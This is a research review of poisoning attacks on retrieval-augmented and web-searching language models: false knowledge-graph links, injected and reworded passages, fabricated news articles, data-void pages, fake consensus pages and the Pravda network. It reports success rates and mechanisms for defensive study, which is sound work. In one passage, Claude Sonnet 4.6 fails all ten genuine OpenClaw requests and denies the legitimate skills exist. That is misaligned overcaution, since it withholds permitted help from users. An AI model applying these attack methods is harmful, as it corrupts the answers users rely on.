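In a knowledge graph, a retriever can follow links as well as match text, so one false link can bring genuine facts along with it. *RAG Safety* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the film *Manchester by the Sea*, which the graph correctly records as filmed in Manchester, a town in Massachusetts. An attacker adds a false link from that Manchester to England. The system then follows the links from the film to Manchester, to England and to the United Kingdom, and names the wrong country, even though the first and last links are genuine.

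Zhao and colleagues tested four graph-based systems against an attacker who could insert a few links but not delete any. The systems retrieved at least one injected link for over 90% of attacked questions. Retrieval didn't always change the answer, because the language model sometimes ignored links that conflicted with what it had learnt in training. Models that were better at reasoning over graphs were more easily misled.

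*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, a master's thesis by He (2026), compared poisoning text with poisoning a graph on one system. A graph might be harder to poison than text, or one false relation in it might do more harm than many false passages. The system was LightRAG, an open-source program that retrieves text passages and also uses a language model to build a graph from them. It held 850 passages of official guidance on UK building regulations, and the 150 test questions covered details such as the minimum width of a staircase. The hypotheses and statistical tests were registered before the first attack.

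The text attack followed the PoisonedRAG design, with one, three or five passages per question. In the thesis, an attack succeeded only if the answer contained the attacker's value, omitted the correct one and was not a refusal. This criterion was much stricter than the one Li and colleagues used. The figures below average the two halves of the question set, which were poisoned separately.

| Injected passages per question | Injected share of cited references | Attack success | Correct value missing |
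|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 13.3% | 37.1% |
| 3 | 32% | 16.2% | 47.8% |
| 5 | 42% | 24.2% | 61.1% |

Retrieval can't explain the increase, because the system retrieved the injected passage every time, even when there was only one. The attacker also didn't need a majority. The number of genuine references per answer grew from about 3.5 to 7, but the number of injected references grew faster.

Volume mattered more in this system than in the controlled test on Natural Questions, probably partly because the genuine evidence was good. LightRAG answered about 90% of the questions correctly before the attack, so a clear official statement usually contradicted a lone false passage. The stricter scoring also contributes, because an answer that gives both values doesn't count. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to separate these explanations.

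One type of false passage worked without being injected in large numbers. In three case studies, He added a fabricated notice saying that a 2026 amendment had changed a value. All 18 answers repeated the new value and presented the amendment as current. None counted as a successful attack, because the answers also mentioned the old value as the one replaced, but a builder who followed them would have used the false value.

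For the graph attack, each passage asserted a false relation about something that several parts of the regulations mention, such as a common building element. The thesis predicted that this would work better than the text attack, but with five passages per question it succeeded on 22 of the 150 questions, against 33 for the text attack. A question counted as a success if at least two of three attempts succeeded. These results don't establish that the text attack is better, because the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests, and seven of the graph attack's failures were questions for which it produced no passage. They also come from a single system with one language model and a small store.

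The text attack also works without the graph. In a run without it, accuracy on the attacked questions that the system answered fell from 91.6% to 70.7%.

The graph did give false claims a second route into the prompt. When LightRAG reads a new document, it merges what it extracts into descriptions of entities and relations, which it later adds to the prompt alongside the retrieved passages. He captured six prompts for two questions after a filter had removed the injected passages, and all six still contained the false claim in those descriptions. Two questions are too few to show how common this is, but a graph-based system can still pass the attacker's text to the reader when occupancy is zero.

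## Do language models count sources or weigh them?

Suppose the retriever returns two engineers' notes that name PostgreSQL and three web pages that name MongoDB. A model that gave the engineers' notes more weight would answer PostgreSQL, while one that counted sources would answer MongoDB. Counting can be sensible if done properly. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), which deals with duplicated news, points out that the newsroom two-source rule counts independent sources, not publications. Experiments suggest that language models give some weight to who made a statement, but that the number of times it appears in the text often matters more, even when every appearance has the same source.

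### Which sources do models prefer?

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave thirteen open-weight models pairs of tables about the same fictional person, building or organisation. The tables in each pair differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose between the two values. Everything in the tables was invented, including the government agencies, newspapers, private individuals and social media accounts named as sources, so the models couldn't know the answer from training. The models had 3 to 72 billion parameters and came from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families.

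The researchers first measured how much probability a model gave to value A when neither table had a source. They then added the sources and measured again:

source preference = *P*(A | tables with sources) − *P*(A | tables without sources)

If a model gives value A a probability of 50% without sources, and 62% when A comes from a newspaper and B from a social media user, its measured preference for the newspaper is 12 percentage points. Subtracting the probability without sources removes any preference for the value itself. Schuster and colleagues averaged the result over 7,440 pairs and presented each pair in both orders.

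Government sources ranked first, then newspapers, with individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the thirteen models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. All of them preferred a table with any source to one marked as having none, and they tended to favour newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers.

Models do weigh sources, but they go by the source's label, which an attacker may be able to write. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a claimed source changes how much weight a model gives to evidence, even when nothing in the text authenticates the claim. Asking a model which sources it finds credible isn't a reliable check either. When Schuster and colleagues did this, the model's answers in 38 of 195 comparisons showed a significant preference opposite to the one it had shown when choosing between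 tables.

### Repetition can reverse the preference

Schuster and colleagues then tested three arrangements that set one government table against social media users who agreed with one another. The figures below are the average changes in source preference from a baseline with one table on each side.

| Social media side | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different users | 33.90 |
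| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.04 |
| One table that names both users | 6.17 |

In both arrangements with two tables, all thirteen models switched to the social media side. When one table named both users, they kept their original preference for the government. The switch therefore came from showing the text twice, and adding a second user made little difference whether the text appeared once or twice.

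*How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) takes this result to suggest that models count how often words occur, not how many sources agree. That may be too general, because *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) also split and merged records without changing their content, and found that the effect depended on the model.

Telling the models to assess the sources and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original order. Newer models may follow such instructions better. When Shao and colleagues told Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to count each source once in the puzzles described earlier, the models did so almost exactly. Unlike a coalition's pages, though, those puzzles made it clear which reports shared a source.

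Training worked better than instructions. Schuster and colleagues trained a copy of Gemma-3-4B, one of their smallest models, to give the same answers with repetition as the original model gave without it. Let *U* be a prompt with two conflicting tables and *R* the same prompt with one table repeated. The training minimised

0.2 · *D*(original on *U*, copy on *U*) + 0.8 · *D*(original on *U*, copy on *R*)

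where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The first term preserves the original preferences and the second penalises any change caused by repetition. The training data used only newspapers and individuals as sources, and the tests used governments and social media.

The training, combined with a prompt to consider credibility, reduced the effect of repeating a social media table from 33.2 points to 7.2. Without repetition, the preference for the government over social media rose from 3.4 points to 9.1. On these averages, repeating the social media table once would no longer make the model prefer it to the government source. In the comparison between a government source and no source, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2%, while the model kept 72.5% of its original preference.

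This result is encouraging, but it comes from one small model choosing between two options without writing out any reasoning, and the test added only one extra copy. Schuster and colleagues also acknowledge that deleting duplicates would have solved the problem in their setting, where the repeated tables were identical.

### Repetition in longer documents

The same bias appears when the conflicting statements are buried in a long text. Kurfalı and Östling (2025), in *Conflicting Needles in a Haystack*, took about 5,000 words of Wikipedia text and inserted three incompatible answers to a question about an invented place. Each answer appeared once, twice or five times. They tested 1,764 combinations of repetition, position, subject and layout, and estimated how each factor changed the odds that a model would select an answer.

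Repeating an answer raised its odds in all eight open models tested, which had 3 to 70 billion parameters. In the baseline layout, mentioning the answer five times instead of once multiplied its odds by 63.05 for Llama-3.1-8B but only by 2.34 for Llama-3.3-70B. If the three answers were otherwise equally likely, the repeated answer's chance would rise from 33% to 97% in the smaller model and to 54% in the larger one.

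These figures, which come from the probabilities that the models assigned to each answer, are not enough to conclude that larger models resist repetition. When Kurfalı and Östling analysed written answers that named just one candidate, the multiplier for Llama-3.3-70B was 138.5. More repetition also didn't always strengthen the effect. For Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B, the probability-based effect was larger with two mentions than with five.

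The models' answers seldom mentioned that the text contradicted itself. Averaged over the eight open models and two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-nano, 82.6% of written answers gave a single candidate, 14.2% mentioned more than one, and 3.1% were refusals. In a preliminary run on 50 documents, the larger GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 consistently detected the conflict and typically refused to choose a candidate. Kurfalı and Östling didn't test those two further, partly because of cost.

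Kurfalı and Östling (2026), in *Conflict Blindness*, describe a follow-up with twelve multilingual models, including some from the GPT-5 family. The models still overwhelmingly gave one answer when the news text was about 1,000 words long, but at about 25,000 words some of them sometimes found neither answer. The study varied the language of the conflicting statements, not how often they appeared, so it doesn't show whether the newer models favour repetition.

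### Is it better to reword a claim or to find new evidence?

An attacker can repeat one argument in different words or supply several different arguments. GroupQA, the dataset behind *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, makes it possible to compare the two. It contains 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether nuclear power is renewable, and 15,058 web documents that each support one side. When a model saw all the documents for a question, about nine on average, its answer matched the majority side 68 to 73% of the time.

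In the main comparison, the model first answered from memory, then read up to ten documents that all opposed its answer. The documents were either distinct or paraphrases of a single one. The table shows how often the model changed its answer.

| Model | Distinct documents | Paraphrases of one document |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |
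| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |

Paraphrases did better than distinct documents in all four models, by 6 to 12 percentage points. The averages come from a random subset of 200 questions, so chance could explain part of the gap for any one model, but it is a poor explanation for the same result in all four. The writing may also have contributed, since a language model produced the paraphrases, whereas the distinct documents were paragraphs from web pages, three quarters of which the labelling models had rated as weak evidence.

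For Llama-3.1-70B, distinct documents were more effective than paraphrases when there were only one or two, but paraphrases overtook them as the number grew. Paraphrases' advantage also shrank when the prompt already contained one document on each side. In that case, Llama-3.1-70B changed its answer less often, and distinct documents had more effect than paraphrases. The results were less consistent in smaller models, where paraphrases sometimes still had more effect.

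That helps to explain an apparent disagreement with Li and colleagues, whose attack worked better when the three injected passages gave different evidence than when they reworded the same evidence. The models they tested were usually given genuine passages as well. Rewording may be enough when nothing in the prompt contradicts the claim, but different evidence works better when genuine passages contradict it.

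Document order had a smaller effect. With one document on each side, Llama-3.1-70B was 3.5% more likely to keep its original answer if the supporting document came first.

*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* also reports that larger models' answers are harder to change, and describes DeepSeek-R1-8B as about ten times as volatile as Llama-3.1-70B. The figures behind that comparison nearly match the change in each model's average answer, where shifts towards yes and towards no cancel out. The full set of documents changed DeepSeek's answer on 17.1% of questions and Llama's on 12.1%, a much smaller difference.

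A user can't easily discover any of this by asking the model. For only 26% of questions, Llama-3.1-70B identified the document that had most influenced its answer. Asking the models to reason step by step shifted their probabilities by less than half a percentage point on average.

### Why do exact copies sometimes fail?

Lee and Kim found a case where near-identical copies rarely produced the planted answer. They gave Qwen2.5-72B ten passages for each of 500 questions. Six were injected, two supported the correct answer and two were filler. The injected passages were almost identical in one version and made the same claim in different words in the other.

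| Outcome | Near-identical copies | Differently worded passages |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 16.4% | 19.2% |
| Attacker's answer | 4.0% | 22.8% |
| Refusal | 38.2% | 30.8% |
| Other wrong answer | 41.4% | 27.2% |

Rewording the passages made the attacker's answer 5.7 times as common. It also gets them past simple duplicate filters, so an attacker trying to avoid detection by rewording passages may also make them more persuasive.

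This seems to contradict the experiment with tables, where a single exact copy was enough to reverse a preference. The choice of model can't explain the discrepancy, because Schuster and colleagues also included Qwen2.5-72B among the thirteen models they tested. Several differences between the experiments' designs could contribute to it.

One difference is whether the model could refuse to answer. Schuster and colleagues made the model choose between two values, so any extra weight on the repeated table moved the result towards it. Lee and Kim's prompt included an example in which the right response was "Unknown". When Schuster and colleagues offered a similar option, without any repetition, Qwen2.5-72B gave it an average probability of 29.8%. Given six suspiciously similar passages that conflict with two others, a model may well answer "Unknown". But this can't be the whole explanation,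 because the models in the Wikipedia experiment could also refuse but usually picked an answer.

The quality of the passages may matter more. A model with eight billion parameters wrote them, and the quality check rejected a group only if three or more of its six passages supported only the correct answer, so a passage that didn't clearly support either answer could get through. Six separate versions give an attacker more chances to state the claim well than six copies of one passage, which might be vague. This would fit the large share of other wrong answers when the passages were copies. Even among the differently worded groups in the final benchmark, a manual audit of 100 found only 76 that met its strict standard for supporting the planted answer.

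The questions differed too. Lee and Kim used real questions, which a model may already be able to answer or guess from its training. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* found that models are more likely to adopt an error when it matches an answer they already rate as plausible. A false birthplace has to override what the model learnt in training if the person is famous, but not if the person is invented.

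The two experiments also made different comparisons. Schuster and colleagues compared two copies with one, while Lee and Kim compared six copies with six rewordings. Lee and Kim had no condition with a single injected passage, so the 4.0% doesn't show that repetition is useless, as one copy might have done even less. To settle the matter, an experiment would need to vary the number of copies, the wording and the model's freedom to refuse separately. Until then, the safest reading is that exact repetition can sway a model when the claim is clear and the model has little other evidence, and that varied wording makes the attack more reliable.

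### Harm that attack success doesn't count

The attack rarely succeeded with near-identical copies, but the model still answered just 16.4% of questions correctly. Lee and Kim capture this by sorting responses into four outcomes. If a response names both the correct and the planted answer, they categorise it by whichever comes first.

Refusals and other wrong answers made up 47 to 66% of outputs under attack, but they were even more common before the attack. The harm is easier to see in the questions that each model had answered correctly with no injected passages. The table shows how each model answered those questions when it read the fixed set of ten, with six differently worded injected passages.

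| Reader | Still correct | Attacker's answer | Refusal | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 30.4% | 26.2% | 31.4% | 12.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 22.5% | 21.0% | 46.4% | 10.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 29.1% | 26.6% | 17.3% | 27.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 22.9% | 26.9% | 39.0% | 11.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.7% | 22.0% | 41.0% | 15.3% |

The models lost between 69.6% and 78.3% of their correct answers, but they gave the attacker's answer in only 27 to 38% of those cases. The other losses would still serve an attacker who only wants to make the system useless. Some of the loss probably comes from the test itself, since the fixed set leaves the model with only two supporting passages. Strict marking also counts some acceptable answers as wrong.

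When the injected passages had to compete for retrieval, they took about four of the ten places on average. Correct answers fell by 8.5 to 15.5 percentage points, while the attacker's answers rose by 13.5 to 20.9. Refusals became less common. Many of the planted answers must therefore have replaced refusals or other mistakes, and attack success alone would have overstated the loss of accuracy. Attack success can overstate or understate that loss, depending on how much of the prompt the attacker controls.

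### One source against three

Counting sources should protect a system when most of them are honest. Pradhan and Goley (2026) tested this in *Trust, but Don't Verify* with simulated workplace conversations in which four sources estimated figures such as how many customers a company retains. One of the sources, an analyst, sometimes disagreed with the other three. The models were Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, OLMo 3.1 Think and a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters.

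The researchers measured the analyst's influence as

(*ŷ* − *c*)/(*a* − *c*)

where *ŷ* is the model's estimate, *a* is the analyst's figure and *c* is the average of the others. The result is 0 if the model follows the majority and 1 if it follows the analyst.

When the analyst only stated a figure, the figure had almost no influence. When the analyst also described a plausible method and gave valid statistics, its influence rose to between 0.24 for Qwen and 0.72 for Sonnet. Statistics that were impossible given the described study raised it nearly as much, to between 0.24 and 0.67.

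One fabricated result gave a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03%, which is far too narrow for 2,400 observations. All six models identified this flaw at least 95% of the time when they reviewed the claim on its own. In the conversation, the five models whose reasoning was visible questioned it in only 12 to 29% of cases, and often relied on the analyst anyway. In one example, the majority put retention at about 82% and the analyst put it at 49%. Sonnet called the analyst's interval suspicious but still estimated 52 to 55%.

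Medical evidence raises a similar problem because several papers may report the same trial. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that a model can recognise this and still give the trial too much weight.

Explicit warnings made the models more sceptical of valid statistics as well as impossible ones. Pradhan and Goley conclude that no prompt produced selective judgement. This is slightly too harsh, because an instruction to check the statistics reduced the influence of impossible figures on Opus by 0.24 and of valid ones by only 0.05. The same instruction did not make Sonnet more selective, since it reduced the influence of impossible figures by 0.15 and of valid ones by 0.17.

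In the database example, three agreeing web pages might easily outweigh a configuration file, because the file gives no method or explanation. A note in which an engineer explains how they checked the server would have a better chance. But a false page can include an equally convincing explanation, and might then prevail against three accurate records without any padding. The experiment didn't repeat any source's message, so it doesn't show how much repetition affects these newer models.

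### Fabricated news and forecasts

A padding attack can also do damage without changing an answer outright. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) studied systems that use news articles to estimate the probability of an event. They used 500 questions with known outcomes and a store of 17.4 million news articles. For each question, the system retrieved twenty articles from the previous sixty days, rated their relevance, summarised the best ones and took the median of five forecasts.

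The attacker added articles written by a language model, each supporting the same outcome from a different angle, such as a breaking report or an expert discussion. Five articles supporting "yes" raised the probability given by the basic forecaster, built on Qwen2.5-7B, by an average of 21.5 percentage points. The probability rose above 50% for 74% of the questions where it had been below that level. The forecaster's estimate of the chance that the company behind the cryptocurrency Tether would become insolvent in 2025 rose from 15% to 95%.

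Part of the effect arose because this forecaster treated coverage itself as evidence that something would happen. Five balanced articles on the same subject raised the forecast by 0.036 and moved 30% of the eligible questions above 50%. The false content therefore accounts for the remaining shift of about 0.179 and 44 percentage points of the flip rate, which are still large effects.

| False articles added | Average shift | Questions moved above 50% |
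|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 56% |
| 5 | 0.215 | 74% |
| 10 | 0.27 | 89% |

As in Li and colleagues' controlled test, the first false text had more effect than any later one, though here the later articles still had an effect. The later articles also increased the attacker's share of the texts the system kept after rating them for relevance. False articles averaged 5.8 out of 6 for relevance, compared with 3.4 for genuine ones.

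Stricter selection made this worse. A second version of the forecaster kept at most five articles instead of ten, and its instructions stressed how rarely such events happen. It was more accurate without an attack, but five false articles shifted its forecasts by 0.290. On average, 3.7 of the five articles it kept were false, compared with 4.1 of ten in the basic version. A third forecaster, built on a version of Llama-3.1-8B, shifted by 0.157.

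These were weak forecasters to begin with. Lu and Zhang scored them with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where lower is better. The basic version scored 0.250 before the attack, the same as a forecaster who answered 50% every time. Always answering 15%, the share of events that happened, would have scored 0.127. All three forecasters used models with seven or eight billion parameters, and a better forecaster's answers might be harder to change.

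The claimed publisher made almost no difference. The average shift was 0.215 when the articles carried the names of major news agencies and 0.212 when they carried obscure ones. This is surprising because Schuster and colleagues found a clear preference for institutions. A likely reason is that the system reduced each article to bullet points about its content before forecasting, so the publisher's name may never have reached the final prompt.

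## Does padding work on web search and the open internet?

In most experiments so far, the researchers put the false texts into the knowledge base themselves. An attacker on the open web first has to get pages into a search engine's results, because those are all a chatbot can read when it looks something up. How hard that is depends on what else people have written about the subject.

A data void is a search topic with little or no reliable material. Golebiewski and boyd described the problem for ordinary search engines in 2019, and *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) applies it to chatbots. In the paper's example, a parent asks whether a supplement called Ulvexa is safe for a child. If a seller has just made up the name, the seller's page may be the only relevant result. An attacker in a data void doesn't need padding, because there is nothing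 to outnumber. With a well-known medicine, the seller would have to outrank hospitals and health agencies to reach the first ten results, and would need several pages there to outnumber them.

Data voids can also close, as Mannino, Garcia and colleagues (2025) showed in *Data Void Exploits* by reconstructing the history of one from date-limited Google searches. In 2017 the name Nellie Ohr began to appear in a conspiracy theory about the investigation into Donald Trump and Russia, and the first sites to fill the search results supported the theory. Articles debunking it then climbed the rankings, and the lead alternated between the two sides until the results settled after two years. The researchers measured each side's prominence by adding up 1/rank for its pages. Two pages in second and third place score 0.83 on this measure, while a single page in first place scores 1, so position can matter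 more than the number of pages.

A knowledge graph has a void wherever a link is missing, such as the one between a person and their place of birth. Programs that fill in missing links score each possible link, and an attacker can add facts that raise the score of a false one. Mannino and colleagues illustrate this with the false claim that Barack Obama was born in Kenya, which a defender counters by adding facts that favour Hawaii. The experiments in *Data Void Exploits* only simulate web search, using Wikipedia pages in place of the web. In 95% of cases, a defender who published the most influential pages first did better than one who published in random order.

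### One page on an invented topic

Guerra and colleagues tested data voids on the live web. They invented 56 claims about business, health, law, politics and technology, and published one machine-written page about each. One page claimed that green jackets at an AI summit in New Delhi were coordinated political branding. After 25 days, the researchers asked ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every claim in three tones (neutral, excited and sceptical) and collected 504 answers.

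The planted page appeared in 31% of the answers, and the green-jackets page appeared in all nine of its own answers. The rate depended mostly on where the page was.

| System | Established site | New site, submitted to Google | New site, not submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 14% | 0% |
| Sonar Pro | 52% | 30% | 0% |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 38% | 43% | 0% |

These rates count every answer in which a planted page appeared, even if the chatbot only listed the link or expressed doubt. Of the 156 such answers, seven only listed the link and 40 gave a warning or hedged. The other 109, or 22% of all 504 answers, passed on the invented content without warning or hedging.

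Sceptical questions did little to keep the page's content out of answers, but they made warnings more common. Among answers that used the page's content, 41% included a warning when the question was sceptical, compared with 16% when it was neutral.

Every question in the test included the invented term or claim, as though the user had already heard of it, which made the attack easier. A parent who asked which supplements are safe for children might never come across Ulvexa.

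The experiment shows that widely used chatbots will repeat a claim from a single unknown page when they find nothing better. It doesn't measure padding, because each claim had only one page. It also has no proper comparison with well-covered subjects. The closest was a nonsensical claim about a nail company, which the researchers attached to the heavily reported Epstein case. The claim appeared in one of nine answers, and Guerra and colleagues treat this result as only an anecdote.

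The last column of the table shows that none of the fifteen pages on unsubmitted sites appeared in any answer. This suggests that an attacker might do no better with a thousand such pages than with one.

### Does agreement add anything to authority?

In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied what happens once false pages reach the top of the search results. They gave 13 models 44 requests for a product or service in health, finance, law and consumer technology. The models used a search program that returned saved Google results with false ones swapped in. An attack succeeded if the model recommended the attacker's brand.

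In the single-authority condition, one page that looked like an institution's replaced the top result. In the synthetic-consensus condition, three pages replaced the top three results. These pages appeared to come from different types of source, such as an institution, a news site and a forum, and none cited the others. The compound condition also used three pages: an institutional page, a review that cited it and a forum post that cited both.

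| Models | Single authority | Synthetic consensus | Compound |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 | 14.2% | 24.8% | 37.2% |
| Three Gemini models | 23.5% | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Ten other models | 11.4% | 15.2% | 29.3% |

For many models, several agreeing pages are little more effective than one authoritative page. On average, three agreeing pages misled models about ten percentage points more often than one authoritative page, but most of that difference comes from the Gemini models. For the other ten models, the difference was less than four points, and two of them, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, were misled less often by three pages than by one.

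The compound attack was much more effective against those ten models, although its pages openly depended on one another. A careful reader would see the review and the forum post as repeating the first page, but most of the models seem to have taken the citations as further support.

A follow-up test with Gemini 3 Flash examined the number of pages separately from the number of apparent sources. The attack succeeded 39% of the time with one consensus page, 55% with two and 77% with three. Repeating the single institutional page two or three times made almost no difference. The consensus attack is therefore also unlikely to have worked just by pushing out genuine results, because the copies took up the same places in the search results.

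That result seems to conflict with the experiment by Schuster and colleagues, in which repeating one source's table was enough to reverse a preference. The difference may arise because their models had to choose between two values, whereas Gemini could recommend any brand or none. Gemini 3 Flash was also the model most easily swayed by consensus, so other models may not show the same steep rise with each new source.

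The choice of model mattered more than the type of attack. Across all the attacks, including some that hid text in a page, Gemini 3 Flash recommended the attacker's brand 31.4% of the time, GPT-5.4-mini 0.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never. When Chen and colleagues added instructions to check sources and cross-check claims, the rate for Gemini 3 Flash fell to 24.6%. The rate for MiniMax-M2.7 fell further, from 17.4% to 6.1%.

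GPT-5.4-mini's resistance disappeared on a less familiar subject. Chen and colleagues asked it to recommend skills, which are add-ons for AI agents, for a program called OpenClaw. Three pages named the same nonexistent skill, and the model gave the command to install it in all ten tests. They suggest that GPT models search little and rely on what they already know, though the experiment did not test this. If so, an obscure add-on would be close to a data void for these models, because they would know little that could contradict the false pages.

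Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected the fake skill every time, but it also failed to give a useful answer to any of the ten genuine requests made without an attack. In eight of those, it denied that OpenClaw or a skill for it was legitimate.

All of this happened in simulated search. Chen and colleagues published nothing on the web and assumed that the attacker's pages would rank at the top. Guerra and colleagues got pages into real search results, but only one at a time and almost always for searches with no competing pages. Neither experiment shows that an attacker could get three apparently independent pages into the top results for a well-covered question, as a padding attack on mortgage advice, for example, would require.

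### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected attempt to influence chatbots by mass publishing is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentary in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimated that the network publishes 3.6 million articles a year. Few people read the articles. One of the network's English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month.

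The American Sunlight Project suspected that the articles were meant for language models and called the practice "LLM grooming". In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, its researchers describe influencing chatbots as a "potential intent". The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) considers the intention almost certain in *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026).

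Two audits reached very different conclusions about whether padding works. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) of NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, put the figure at 5%.

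| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 450 from ten chatbots | 416 from four chatbots |
| Subjects | 15 false claims spread by the network | 13 questions: 5 from NewsGuard, 3 on widely debunked claims, 5 on details found only in Pravda stories |
| Wording | One neutral version, one that assumed the claim was true, one that tried to elicit misinformation | A yes-or-no question with a request for sources |
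| Counted as repeating the claim | Stating it, even with a caveat | Confirming it |
| Repeated the claim | 33.6% | 5.0% |
| Linked to a Pravda site | 12.4% | 8.2% |

The chatbots linked to Pravda sites at fairly similar rates in the two audits. The audits differ mainly on how the chatbots handled the false claims, and differences in prompt wording and scoring probably explain much of that gap. Two of NewsGuard's three kinds of prompt pushed the chatbot towards the false claim, according to its report (reposted by the AI Incident Database, 2025). NewsGuard did not publish the full set of prompts, and the report gives no separate results for the neutral ones, so readers can't tell how often an ordinary question produced a false answer.

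The two audits share five claims but worded their questions differently. For example, NewsGuard asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", and six of ten chatbots repeated the false story that the Ukrainian president had blocked Donald Trump's social network. Alyukov and colleagues asked *whether* he had banned it. They put that question to the chatbots 32 times, and their appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*, lists no links to Pravda sites in the responses.

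The later date may have helped, as well as the wording. Alyukov and colleagues ran their test in April 2025, several weeks after NewsGuard published its findings, and by then a search could find articles debunking the story. In November 2025, a writer for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) tried two of NewsGuard's prompts on ChatGPT and Copilot. Both chatbots rejected the claims and linked to fact-checkers. The test was informal, but the result is what we would expect if reliable coverage had filled the void.

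Neither headline figure measures the Pravda network's own effect. In the NewsGuard audit, about 151 answers repeated a false claim, but only 56 answers linked to a Pravda story, and some of those debunked the claim. In the other audit, only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim, and Gemini, which gave 14 of the 21 false answers, never linked to a Pravda site. The chatbots could have found the same claims elsewhere, because the network copies from other outlets, or made a mistake without any source.

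### Flooding or data voids?

Alyukov and colleagues argue that data voids explain the links better than deliberate manipulation does. None of the 96 answers about widely debunked claims linked to a Pravda site, compared with 9% of answers to the NewsGuard questions and 12.5% of answers to questions about details that only Pravda stories mentioned. If the network had influenced the chatbots broadly, the links should have appeared for all three kinds of question. Copilot gave 28 of the 34 answers with links, so the evidence comes mostly from one product.

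The pattern is good evidence that Pravda pages appear where competition is weak, but it doesn't rule out an effect of volume. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, argues that false stories come to fill a void through repetition across fringe sites. Ridl, a site about Russian politics, likewise sees no contradiction between the audits, because propaganda does best on obscure subjects.

Alyukov and colleagues reply that a network trying to exploit voids would concentrate on obscure stories, whereas Pravda translates pro-Kremlin material of every kind. This is a fair argument about the network's intention but a weaker one about its effect, because a network that copies everything will have pages on many obscure subjects whether or not anyone chose them.

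Volume could therefore help in two ways. Millions of articles on different subjects could fill many voids with a page or two each, or many articles making the same claim could outweigh honest sources. Only the second is padding. The network does repeat claims, and one chatbot supported the Truth Social story with three articles from the same Pravda site. But neither audit compared claims the network repeated often with claims it published once, so neither can show that the repetition mattered.

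### Live search or training data?

A chatbot can pick up a false claim from a live search or from its training data. One chatbot in the NewsGuard audit cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025, two weeks before the report came out. The article was almost certainly too recent to be in the chatbot's training data, so the audits show that Pravda pages reach chatbots' answers through search.

DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports links to the network in Wikipedia's sources and in Community Notes, the notes that users add to posts on X. A chatbot that reads either could pick up a Pravda claim without visiting a Pravda site.

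The evidence for an effect through training is much weaker. For *Pravda in the pipeline*, DFRLab looked for the network in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use to train models. The archive held 37 English-language Pravda articles in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later, but each monthly release contains about two billion items.

Models don't necessarily learn the text in Common Crawl's archive, because developers filter and deduplicate their data. To look for memorised text, DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, the opening sentence of a 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT. The model reproduced the article almost word for word. The article made false claims about American biological laboratories in Ukraine, and Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times that year.

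DFRLab thinks the repeated archiving is the likely reason, but one article can't establish that. The same test failed to recover anything from a site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian influence operation, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages. A model that can recite an article when given its first sentence may still not repeat the article's claims when someone asks about the subject.

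DFRLab could not run a meaningful test on Pravda itself, because the model's training data ends in December 2023 and most of the network's articles are newer. Its prediction that the archived pages will almost certainly distort future models is therefore an inference. Testing it would require a large open model trained on more recent data, and questions that reveal both what the model asserts and what it has memorised.

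## Can padding be detected from the similarity of the entries?

The fifty MongoDB pages all make the same claim, so they probably resemble one another more than fifty unrelated pages would. A defender can look for that resemblance without knowing who wrote the pages or which database the company really uses.

### Removing near-duplicates

The simplest filter looks for passages that are almost identical and keeps one copy. One way to measure this is token Jaccard overlap, the number of different words that two passages share, divided by the number of different words in the two together:

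*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

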